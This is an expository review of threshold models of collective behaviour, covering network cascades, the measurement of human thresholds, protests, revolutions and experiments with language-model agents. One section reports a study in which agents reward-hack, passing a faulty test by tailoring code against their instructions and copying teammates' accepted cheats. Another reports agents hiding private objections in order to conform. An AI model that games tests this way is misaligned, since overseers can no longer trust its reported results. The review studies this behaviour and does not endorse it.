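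When α is above 1, the distribution of contacts can also affect how quickly κ falls. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal use a family of distributions in which a parameter, α_d, controls how quickly poorly connected people become rare as the average number of contacts grows. When α is below α_d + 2, the rate at which κ falls depends on how common low thresholds are. Above that value, a single contact can persuade almost no one except people with few contacts, so the rate depends on how quickly those people become rare.

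With α_d = 0.75, doubling the number of contacts in an already dense network reduces κ by about 30 per cent if α is 1.5 and by about 70 per cent if α is 4. Raising α above 4 does not change the 70 per cent reduction.

These results assume that a person's threshold is unrelated to how many contacts they have, so they don't apply to the first and last rows of the table above. They also assume that a person's contacts rarely know one another, which is untrue of most groups of friends. κ indicates only whether a single starter could set off a large cascade, not how likely or how large it would be.

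A network can also make a cascade smaller and its size less sensitive to error. Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, studied networks in which many randomly chosen people start at once. When thresholds were similar, participation jumped once the share of starters passed a critical value, but when thresholds were widely spread, it rose smoothly with the number of starters.

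In a formula derived for evenly spread thresholds, the share of people who end up taking part depends on the average number of contacts but not on how unequally contacts are distributed. If 10 per cent of people start and the average is ten contacts, the formula predicts that 57 per cent will end up taking part. If everyone could see everyone else, the same starters would eventually bring in the whole population.

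### Which details a forecaster needs

The mean and spread of the thresholds and the amount of randomness are usually enough to predict what a large, well-mixed crowd will do when its members behave somewhat randomly, provided the crowd is not near its shifted tipping point. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organizers of a large group can concentrate on raising general enthusiasm and be patient, but organizers of a small group with little time need to make sure that the instigators turn up. A forecaster of a small group likewise needs to know the thresholds of the people present, especially the lowest ones.

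On a sparse network, the forecaster also needs to know who sees whom, especially among people whom one or two contacts can persuade. An average threshold can't replace this information because it doesn't show whether those people are connected. However, the forecaster may not need to estimate individual thresholds as precisely. For someone with five contacts, thresholds of 21 and 39 per cent have the same effect, because both require two active contacts.

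Less precise estimates are enough only if thresholds are not close to a point where one more contact becomes necessary. Karampourniotis and colleagues gave everyone a threshold of exactly 50 per cent. Someone with ten contacts then acts once five of them have acted, but would need six if the threshold were even slightly higher. When the researchers added a tiny random variation, the thresholds of about half the population rose above 50 per cent, and the average cascade became abruptly smaller if at least a quarter of the people were starters.

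## How well have human thresholds been measured?

A threshold is hard to measure because it describes what a person would do at every level of participation, and most of those levels never occur. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter compares it to a demand schedule in economics, which lists how much a consumer would buy at each possible price, although shops charge only a few of those prices. Economists rarely study one consumer's schedule. They infer what they can from consumers' characteristics and total sales, and they mainly want to know how far a price will move when conditions change. Granovetter thought researchers could treat thresholds in much the same way.

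A person's threshold is also specific to the situation rather than a fixed trait, and it can change even during a riot. If a large police force arrives, joining becomes more dangerous for everyone, but for some people with strong convictions it also becomes more worthwhile. A threshold measured before the police came may be wrong an hour later. Researchers can put an AI agent in the same situation hundreds of times, but they can't repeat a riot with the same crowd under the same conditions.

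### Thresholds inferred from the order of joining

Researchers usually estimate thresholds after people have acted, by counting how many others acted before each of them. On its own, this count provides almost no information about a group's thresholds, because any 100 people who act one at a time get estimates of 0 to 99. These are the thresholds in Granovetter's first crowd, but the method would also assign them to 100 instigators who broke windows one after another, even though each would have rioted alone.

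Granovetter called the procedure tautological. He valued it as a step towards predicting other people's thresholds from characteristics such as age.

David Dozier tested this idea in his 1977 Stanford doctoral dissertation. His records from 23 rural Korean villages gave the month each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to work out equations that predicted a woman's threshold from her characteristics. He then applied the equations to the other five villages, ran the threshold model forward from the predicted thresholds, and compared the results with what had happened. He also made forecasts with ordinary regression, which ignored thresholds.

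When the equations explained less than half of the variance in thresholds, the threshold model forecast worse than ordinary regression. When they explained slightly more than half, it did far better, and many of its forecasts were close to 100 per cent accurate. This accuracy is surprising because regression bunches the estimated thresholds together. It may mean that the villages were far from a tipping point.

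Granovetter warned that the best forecasts used some variables that could not have been measured before the period being forecast, and that these variables were closely tied to thresholds in ways that left them with no real explanatory power. For example, a woman's approval of contraception in 1973 might result from having used it since 1968, and a forecaster in 1964 would not have had that information. Dozier's test therefore shows that the model can reproduce adoption in new villages from good enough data, but not that anyone could have collected such data in time.

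The women may also not have known how many of their neighbours had adopted. Granovetter mentions "pluralistic ignorance", in which early adopters keep quiet and others don't realize that participation has passed their thresholds. Suppose a woman needs five others to go first, but by the time she has heard of five, 20 have adopted. Estimating her threshold from her place in the order of adoption gives 20. That figure is useful for predicting adoption in another village where women are equally discreet, but it is too high for one where they talk openly.

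### Why joining late does not imply a high threshold

The count can be too high even when people make no mistakes about what their friends are doing. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, give the example of three friends, an instigator and two people with a threshold of 1. After the instigator acts, one of the other two joins, and the last then joins with two friends already active, although one would have been enough. The usual method therefore overestimates the last person's threshold, whichever of the two that is. Berry and colleagues checked every connected network of two to four people, with every set of thresholds that lets all of them join. In 75 per cent of the cases, at least one threshold always remained uncertain.

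The number of others active when someone joins is only an upper bound on that person's threshold. The threshold must also be higher than the number active when the person last looked and did not join. These bounds determine the threshold exactly only if the number rose by one between the two occasions.

Such exact observations can be scarce. In simulated networks of 1,000 people with an average of 12 contacts each, about 721 people joined, and the data revealed the exact thresholds of 113. With an average of 20 contacts, 983 joined and the data revealed only 13 exact thresholds, because more happens between observations when people have more contacts. In another simulation, everyone except the starters had a threshold of 20 per cent of their contacts. The usual method produced estimates spread almost evenly across the whole range, with about a tenth of the people assigned a threshold of 100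 per cent.

Berry and colleagues then followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, assuming that people looked at others' posts whenever they tweeted. About a fifth of first uses had an uncertain threshold, excluding those by people who used a hashtag before any of their contacts did. The threshold was certain in 91 per cent of cases where one contact had already used the hashtag, but in only 66 per cent where two had. For 19 of the hashtags, this uncertainty was enough to reverse a conclusion about social influence. The upper bounds on thresholds implied that people were more likely to adopt a hashtag after a second contact used it than after the first did, and the lower bounds implied the opposite.

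The proposed correction uses only the people whose thresholds can be determined exactly from the data. It fits a regression of their thresholds on their characteristics, then uses it to predict everyone else's thresholds. In simulations, the typical error was 3.1 to 8.1 times the unavoidable error with the usual method, and 1.15 to 1.35 times with the correction. But the simulated conditions favoured the correction, because a single known trait accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in thresholds. That is far more than the share at which Dozier's forecasts became accurate, and real surveys seldom include a trait that predicts thresholds so well.

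A forecaster who treats upper bounds as the thresholds themselves will underestimate the size of cascades. Using the lower bounds as well gives a range for the size, although people who never joined have no upper bound.

Both methods assume that people were responding to one another. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of pedestrians who put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower. If 50 of them put up umbrellas within a minute, the order in which they did it gives them thresholds of 0 to 49, though nearly all were responding to the rain. Berry and colleagues point out that an experiment avoids this problem if the researcher decides how many active contacts each person sees.

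### Predicting norm change in the laboratory

The most successful predictions for people come from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the incentives. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, the computer paired the members at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random times, members began to earn more from green, until all of them did. If paired members chose different colours, each paid a penalty that was larger when more of the group chose the other colour, so the first people to abandon blue paid the most.

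Andreoni and colleagues derived a formula for each person's threshold, the share of others who must have switched before that person will:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + g) × b/p.

Here b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour, p is the largest possible penalty, and g is the number of periods by which a person believes that switching now will bring the change forward. For someone who expects to make no difference, g is 0 and the threshold is the critical share, at which switching is worthwhile even without influencing anyone. If b/p is 0.4, the critical share is 30 per cent. A person who expects to bring the change forward by one period has a threshold of 10 per cent, and one who expects to bring it forward by two will switch even if no one else has.

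The model predicted that groups would change to green if the critical share was below about 35 per cent and stay with blue if it was higher.

| Condition | Critical share | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
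| Baseline with news of preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with a reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the first four conditions, the model correctly predicted 23 of the 24 groups, missing only the group with a critical share of 23 per cent that stayed with blue. Half of these groups changed, so making the same guess every time would have been right for 12. The model also did well when Andreoni and colleagues fitted it to half of the conditions and used it to predict the rest. It correctly predicted every group in an earlier experiment on social conventions by Damon Centola and colleagues.

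These forecasts did not need precise thresholds because the conditions were so far apart. The fitted values of g have a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. With these values, the formula implies that, once everyone preferred green, about 55 per cent of people would go first if the critical share were 30 per cent, but only about 1 per cent if it were 43 per cent. An error of a few points in either figure would not have changed the prediction.

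The last five conditions were harder to predict. The payoffs that determined the critical share were the same as in the baseline, where none of six groups changed, but five groups changed after a single poll in which members stated their preferred colour. A higher g can explain this in the model, since people who know that others also want green expect their own switch to achieve more. But Andreoni and colleagues estimated that increase from how people behaved after the poll. To predict the outcome beforehand, they would have had to measure people's expectations as well as their payoffs, and know how the poll would change those expectations.

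People who scored higher on tests of risk tolerance and nonconformity were more willing to leave the blue norm early, while men and women did not differ significantly. The test scores could help a forecaster find likely instigators, although the experiment did not use them to assign each person a threshold in advance.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Andreoni and colleagues' groups mostly did the same thing when they had the same incentives, but an earlier experiment shows that outcomes can vary widely between groups from one population. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned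 the others to one of eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the participants who chose independently. The variation was larger in a second experiment, which made the counts more prominent by listing songs in order of popularity. The songs independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

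Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. This is true of knowledge about the population, since all eight worlds drew on the same one, as Granovetter's random crowds do. A forecaster who knew how each listener would respond to every possible set of download counts, and the order in which listeners would arrive, could in principle do better, but nobody has that information about a music audience. The experiment supports the idea that social influence makes outcomes vary, but it did not estimate thresholds, so it does not test Granovetter's account of how this happens.

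### Do people join protests because others do?

Field studies have mostly estimated how people respond to others' participation as an average over many people. In *Collective action in networks*, González (2020) studied Chile's 2011 student movement, when hundreds of thousands of high-school students skipped school on national protest days. He had daily attendance records for about 500,000 students in schools that were open on 16 June, the day of the first massive protest. Each student had about 80 present and past classmates on average, and González calculated the share of them who were absent.

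Classmates resemble one another and influence each other in both directions, so a simple comparison exaggerates their influence. González therefore looked at students whose classmates had links to pupils at other schools who had skipped the first protest, on 12 May. Those distant pupils should affect a student's attendance in June only through the classmates they share. In a simple regression, a student was 4.9 percentage points more likely to skip school for each ten-point rise in absence among classmates. The estimate based on the links to other schools was 0.9 points.

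Classmates had no clear influence until about half of them were absent, and each further absence had the greatest effect when around 60 to 70 per cent were absent. González considers this consistent with Granovetter's model. The point at which influence begins is uncertain, because González's 2018 working paper put it at 40 per cent. This ten-point difference between two versions of the same study is several times the margin in most of the normal examples above.

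An average response also doesn't show each student's threshold. When nearly all classmates were absent, a student was about 20 percentage points more likely to skip than when nearly all were present. If thresholds explain this, about a fifth of students had thresholds between those extremes, and the rest would have made the same choice whatever their classmates did. Granovetter wrote that his model would in effect be falsified where most people's thresholds are at 0 or 100 per cent. The Chilean students may be closer to that case than the bend in the curve suggests, although they could also have been responding to people other than classmates.

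Not every student who stayed away from school was protesting. González calculated that about 22 per cent of Santiago's additional absentees attended the rally there, based on estimates of the crowd's size and counts of school uniforms in video images. Others protested at or near their schools, or stayed at home.

*Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in Hong Kong that contradicts the model's basic assumption. The researchers asked people whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest against the authorities and how many others they expected to attend. The day before the protest, they gave a randomly chosen subset truthful information about other people's plans. Those who came to expect more participants were less likely to go, and those who came to expect fewer were more likely to go.

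One explanation is that people want the protest to succeed but would rather leave the effort to others, so they feel less needed when they expect a large turnout. In Granovetter's model, higher participation can only bring more people in. He acknowledged that some decisions work differently. For example, a diner may avoid both an empty restaurant and a full one.

A crowd like the one in Hong Kong would be easier to predict in one respect, because an error in the estimated response would shrink instead of growing. If a one-point rise in expected turnout lowers actual turnout by half a point, the slope of the response is −0.5 and the amplification factor is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. A smooth response that falls as participation rises also meets the 45-degree line only once, so there is no tipping point. But if the slope is steeper than −1, turnout may swing between high and low as people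 react to the previous protest. In such a crowd, assuming the lowest possible thresholds also no longer gives an upper limit on the size of a cascade, whatever the slope.

The Chilean and Hong Kong findings may both be right. González measured the influence of classmates, whose absence from school can make a student feel left out or disloyal, while Cantoni and colleagues changed what people believed about the general turnout. Someone may follow friends to a protest and still decide that a march of strangers doesn't need them. If so, a forecaster needs two response functions, one for friends and one for general turnout, and can't separate them with a survey whose only question is "how many others would have to go?"

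Attending a protest may also change how people respond to the next one. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues indirectly paid randomly chosen Hong Kong university students to attend a protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, but their political beliefs and preferences had not changed, so a survey of opinions would not have detected the difference.

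Research on American neighbourhoods has found similar instability over longer periods. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to find the share of black residents at which white residents began to leave in large numbers. Early studies found no universal figure. Later ones found tipping points that differed between cities and were related to racial attitudes. Between 1970 and 2010, that relation weakened and the availability of housing elsewhere became more important. An estimate from one city and decade may therefore be of little use in another.

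### Hidden preferences and surprising revolutions

Kuran's theory of preference falsification implies that even a revolution's leaders can misjudge how close a society is to revolting. Kuran (1989) notes that the fall of the Shah of Iran surprised foreign intelligence agencies and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile and had the motive and the contacts to find out how many Iranians would join.

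Revolutions nevertheless look inevitable afterwards. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal grievances they had hidden, so historians have plenty of causes to choose from. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) extended the argument to revolutions that had not yet happened. After a Tunisian vegetable seller's self-immolation set off uprisings across the Arab world, Kuran argued in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* that the same could happen wherever repression keeps people from stating their political preferences.

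The writer Tom Slee objects in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that the theory is too easy to apply after the fact. Before an uprising, he argues, a nation that is hiding its discontent looks the same as one that is content. Kuran could accept this, because he uses it to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. But it also means that nobody can confirm the explanation until a revolution has occurred, and that a country without one provides little evidence. Slee asks how the theory applies to Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, where no internal uprising succeeded. Did people hide their opposition, or did they believe in the regime?

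An election sometimes gives a better test, because a secret ballot follows soon after people have stated their preferences in public. Polls on the eve of Nicaragua's 1990 election were wrong, and Kuran attributed this to fear of the Sandinista government. Slee thinks Kuran reached that conclusion too quickly. A poll can also fail because it samples the wrong people, so the gap between poll and vote is evidence of hidden preferences only if other errors are small. Even then, the gap shows whom people support, not how many others would have to protest before they joined in.

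Slee also doubts the assumption, made by Kuran and other cascade theorists, that protest becomes safer as numbers grow. A government can ignore a small demonstration but not a huge one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. If he is right, fear would make some people less willing to join as the crowd grew. Willingness also fell in Hong Kong, but there the reason was a wish to leave the work to others.

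Other scholars have tried to predict revolutions without measuring thresholds. Foran (1997) used a theory of the origins of past social revolutions in the Third World to explore where history might help predict new ones. The sociologist François Chazel partly accepts the argument that revolutions are unpredictable, because it remains too uncertain whether people will mobilize. He traces part of that argument to the historian Niki Keddie, who used the example of Iran to argue that events with drastic consequences need not have equally large causes.

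These positions conflict less if we separate the risk of revolution from its timing. Poverty, repression or a divided elite may make revolution more likely in one country than another, just as a forecaster can know how often random crowds riot without knowing whether the next one will. But even the risk may be hard to infer from such conditions. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to persuade people that opposition to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't, and structural conditions affect the expected number of participants only in the first.

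Simulations can check whether Kuran's theory is coherent. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports experiments with computer agents to find out when political cascades are possible but rare. Such work can identify the conditions that matter, but researchers still have to measure them in a real society, where respondents may be afraid to answer.

### Can warning signs replace measured thresholds?

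A population close to a tipping point should recover slowly from small disturbances. Each step shrinks a disturbance to f times its previous size, where f is the density of thresholds at the equilibrium, and f is close to 1 near a tipping point. In Granovetter's normal example with a mean of 25, a small disturbance takes two or three steps to shrink to a tenth of its size if the standard deviation is 11, about seven steps if it is 12, and about 24 if it is 12.2. An observer can therefore use the speed of recovery to estimate f, and with it the amplification factor, without knowing anyone's threshold.

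Estimating f from successive observations of participation could require far less data than a survey. If participation receives a small random disturbance at every step, 50 observations are enough to estimate f with a standard error of about 0.1. That would usually distinguish the crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 11, where f is 0.39, from the one with a standard deviation of 12, where f is 0.72. An observer could therefore tell that the population was becoming more sensitive, but not how large a shock it could withstand. That margin also depends on how fast the density of thresholds rises above the equilibrium.

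Ecologists have tested such signals more thoroughly than social scientists have. Krueger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered the food web of an entire lake. More than a year before the lake finished changing, it recovered more slowly from disturbances, fluctuated more widely, and produced successive measurements that were more alike. In another lake, researchers stopped adding nutrients once the indicators passed limits set in advance, and a developing algal bloom reversed. The evidence from natural lakes, where nobody controlled the conditions, is weaker. In five well-documented changes, warning signs often appeared, sometimes years ahead, but the different indicators agreed poorly.

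A crowd that has just gathered also has no settled level of participation to recover to. Some actions can't be undone, so if a disturbance leads ten more people to sign a petition, the number of signatures doesn't fall back afterwards. Fear can also make a vulnerable government look stable. In Kuran's example of a government with unanimous public support, opposition takes over only if people expect it to exceed 20 per cent. If nobody has a threshold below that, an outburst involving 5 per cent of the public dies down at once, even though a shock that convinces people that a quarter of the country is about to rebel would still bring the government down.

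With laboratory groups, researchers could test warning signs on many similar transitions, which real societies rarely provide. Andreoni and colleagues propose using their own experiment for this. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2026) have since used machine learning to develop early warnings in an online game.

Whether there is any warning before a sudden collapse may depend on how thresholds are distributed. Krueger and colleagues compare Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under a growing load, in which each fibre breaks at its own threshold and passes its share of the load to the rest. If the thresholds are nearly identical, the first few breaks can destroy the whole bundle without warning. If they vary moderately, partial failures become larger as the collapse approaches. If they vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there may be no sudden collapse. An observer therefore needs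 some idea of how much thresholds differ within a crowd before taking a lack of warning signs to mean that the crowd is safe.

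## What has been measured in AI agents?

Researchers can reset a language model and ask it again, which they can't do with a person. This has let them measure directly how AI agents respond to what others do, in tasks from resharing posts to cheating on tests.

### What a threshold means for a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and usually picks among them at random. The same prompt can produce a yes one time and a no the next, so a single query doesn't reveal a threshold. Repeated queries give a response function instead.

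Baumann and Starnini show how to turn a response function into a distribution of thresholds. In their simulations, an agent decides whether to share a post each time another of its contacts shares it. Let p(m) be the chance that it shares when asked with m sharing contacts. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m) = 1 − [1 − p(1)] × [1 − p(2)] × … × [1 − p(m)].

If p(1) is 0.2 and p(2) is 0.5, 20 per cent of agents share after one contact has shared. Half of the other 80 per cent share after a second contact has, so F(2) is 0.6. The cascade would end the same way if every agent drew a fixed threshold at the start, with 20 per cent drawing a threshold of 1 and 40 per cent a threshold of 2. F is then the cumulative distribution of those thresholds.

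Identical agents can therefore have widely spread thresholds by chance alone. Chance restarted stalled cascades in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, but this kind of chance doesn't, because an agent that has declined decides again only when another contact shares.

Baumann and Starnini made 200 queries per condition, so each measured probability has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Four times as many queries would halve the standard error.

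### Predicting which posts spread

Baumann and Starnini tested mistral:7b, a small model by 2026 standards, on four political posts. In the prompt, they told the model to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. They then showed it a post, told it how many of the peers the user followed supported the post, and asked for a yes or no on resharing it.

They measured the response for agents with up to 155 contacts, then ran full simulations in which the model made every decision. Each network had 1,000 agents. Two types of network linked agents at random, with an average of two contacts in one and five in the other. In the third type, most agents had three to five contacts and a few hubs had far more. Each run began with some randomly chosen agents sharing the post.

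Threshold models usually assume that people respond either to the number of others acting or to the proportion. The agents' behaviour matched neither assumption. An agent with ten contacts shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when two of them had shared it. An agent with 100 contacts shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of them had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had shared it, while an agent with 152 contacts reached that point at about 12 to 18.

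A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. The table gives the chance that an agent shares a post when one of its three contacts has shared it. It also gives the fraction of agents that must start out sharing for at least half to end up sharing, calculated from the measured responses.

| Post | Chance of sharing, 1 of 3 contacts | Starters needed, average of two contacts | Starters needed, average of five contacts | Starters needed, uneven network |
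|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be stopped." | 2% | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations came close to these predictions. When agents had an average of five contacts, the four posts needed 5.9 to 20.6 per cent of agents as starters, compared with a predicted 5.8 to 21.1 per cent. On the uneven network, they needed 5.6 to 14.7 per cent, compared with a predicted 4.4 to 13.3 per cent. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near tipping points to the networks' limited size, which smooths out the jump.

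The measurements also explain why the gun post behaved differently on the sparsest network, where 1.6 per cent of agents were enough to spread it to about 73 per cent. Watts's κ, the number of further ties that each tie carrying the behaviour activates, was 0.79 for that post and at most 0.33 for the others. A single starter would still have failed to spread the post widely, but a few scattered starters together could succeed.

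### Why averaged responses failed

Measuring an agent's response at every number of contacts took about two million queries per post, so a forecaster would like to use one average response for all agents. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging the measured curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network. On the uneven networks, this made the predicted share of agents reached wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post.

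The average gave too much weight to hubs. Only 11 per cent of agents on the uneven network had ten or more contacts, but 94 per cent of the curves in the average were for agents with that many. Hubs share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the average made agents seem more willing to share than they were. It predicted that at most 1 per cent of agents would be needed as starters, but the true figure was 4 to 13 per cent. Weighting the curves by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the error in most cases but never removed it.

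A response measured in one large group gave even worse predictions. Suppose an agent with three contacts responds as an agent with 155 contacts does. If the response depends on the fraction of contacts who share, one sharing contact is almost always enough, and everything spreads. If it depends on the number who share, nothing spreads, because three contacts are never enough.

Baumann and Starnini also derived how an error in the response changes the predicted cascade. For small errors, the change is a weighted sum of the errors at each combination of contacts and sharing contacts. The combinations that agents often meet during the cascade count most. Part of the sum is multiplied by

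χ = 1 / (1 − G′),

where G′ is the average number of further links that lead to active agents because one more link does. This is the amplification factor again, with G′ in place of the density of thresholds. At the tipping point each extra activation causes, on average, exactly one more, so G′ reaches 1 and χ has no finite value.

On networks with an average of five contacts, the formula's prediction of how far averaging would move the tipping point was within about 10 per cent of the simulated shift. The formula fails on the uneven networks, where the error is no longer small and the averaged response predicts a full cascade long before one happens.

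The error is a sum, so chance errors in thousands of separate measurements largely cancel, but an error common to all of them, such as one caused by a slightly different prompt, would not.

The close match between prediction and simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated agents had no memory and received the same prompts as in the measurements. The response function therefore contained everything their decisions depended on, and Baumann and Starnini expected it to work. The remaining discrepancies are more puzzling for that reason. The post about the police, and to a lesser extent the one about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than predicted. On both random networks, the full simulations of the police post were closer to the averaged prediction than to the one that should have been correct.

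### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how they respond to reward hacking by others. Reward hacking is a form of misconduct in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

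Agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of cheats in this record. Each cheat had a label showing that the system had accepted it.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

These rows are points on a cumulative threshold distribution. For gpt-5.6-terra, 17 per cent of agents were instigators, another 41 per cent needed to see one agent cheat, and 32 per cent still refused after seeing three cheat. The estimates are rough because each condition had 78 agents, so a figure of 58 per cent is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

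For gpt-4.1, the table implies that a team's behaviour depends heavily on luck. If agents start independently, a team of 16 has a 22 per cent chance of containing no instigator. If there is one, nearly every agent that sees the accepted cheat will copy it. An evaluator might conclude that the model was honest or thoroughly dishonest depending on which team they watched, just as Granovetter's newspaper reporters drew opposite conclusions about their two crowds.

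Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although 84 cases are too few to rule out a rare exception. Other models from the same company may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The share of instigators depended on whether agents read a sentence explaining that the system would label a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 gpt-5.6-luna agents who worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated. Of the 68 who worked in teams with an empty record and did not read it, four cheated. The sentence described the grading accurately and did not encourage cheating, but it coincided with a rise in instigators from 6 to 44 per cent. In Granovetter's normal example, a shift of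 two points is enough to tip some of the crowds.

Labels and warnings also affected how many agents cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating if nobody had accepted the cheat. One unlabelled cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but 12 did so after one warning and two after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A response function for this behaviour would have to include the number of cheaters, the number of warnings and how the system had treated earlier cheats.

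An agent's own history can also change its threshold. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and the record had no labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the experiment, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

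The planted cheater can't have caused all of this. At most six of the 191 live agents in a network (about 3 per cent) could see its code in the first round, yet 11 per cent cheated in that round. One possible reason is that agents sometimes cheat even without a cheat to copy. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent did so when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a response measured on one task may be a poor guide to the response on another.

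### Agents that keep their objections to themselves

Researchers have to guess how much opposition Kuran's citizens hide, but they can assign hidden opposition to AI agents. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran 100 discussions of a policy, such as a return to the office, among groups of 20 agents. The prompts gave 16 agents in each group reasons to oppose the policy privately, told them that others seemed to support it, and asked them to fit in. This creates the pluralistic ignorance that Granovetter mentioned, in which most people misjudge what the others think.

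In all eight models, most of these agents (64 to 94 per cent) conformed in public. When both the remark about others' support and the request to fit in were removed, 52 to 92 per cent still conformed, so the instructions do not account for all of the conformity.

After two rounds, a new message expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. YS counted a cascade if public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. GPT-4o had cascades in 48 per cent of the discussions and Kimi-K2.7 in none. The other six models ranged from 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 26 per cent for Qwen3 235B.

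These rates depend heavily on how a cascade is defined. Averaged over the eight models, 16 per cent of discussions had a cascade, but the figure is 35 per cent if a rise of 10 points is enough and 4.9 per cent if it takes 50 points. GPT-4o is the most responsive model at every cut-off, but estimates of how often dissent spreads differ by a factor of seven between these two cut-offs.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. A program classified each statement by keywords, so "concerns" counted as opposition and "reasonable" as support. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, people agreed with the program 82 per cent of the time, but they found conformity in 70 per cent of cases, compared with the program's 58 per cent. But both methods gave a cascade rate of 3 per cent.

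A stronger message did not always have a stronger effect. When the dissenter mentioned having spoken to several people with the same concerns, GPT-4o's cascade rate rose from 48 to 64 per cent. When the dissenter instead cited an anonymous poll in which 80 per cent opposed the policy, the rate fell to 25 per cent. In Granovetter's model, learning of more opposition can never make anyone less willing to join it. The messages differed in wording as well as in numbers, and the poll measured opinions rather than actions, so this is only weak evidence that the model's assumption fails. It is still a good reason to measure the response at high levels of opposition instead of assuming that it keeps rising.

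YS suggests that simulated societies may be more stable than human ones, where hidden opposition sometimes surfaces very quickly. It is hard to compare the two without people in the same discussions. Famous revolutions are also a poor guide to how often a single dissenter succeeds, because few people remember the dissenters who got no response.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

Some experiments let agents change their minds in either direction. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups two options with nothing to choose between them. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's current choices and picked again. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance of picking the first was approximately

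P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how steeply an agent responds to a small majority. In terms of shares, it is the slope of the response at an even split. If β is below 1, a small majority fades away, and if β is above 1, it grows. This is the same stability condition as on Granovetter's diagram.

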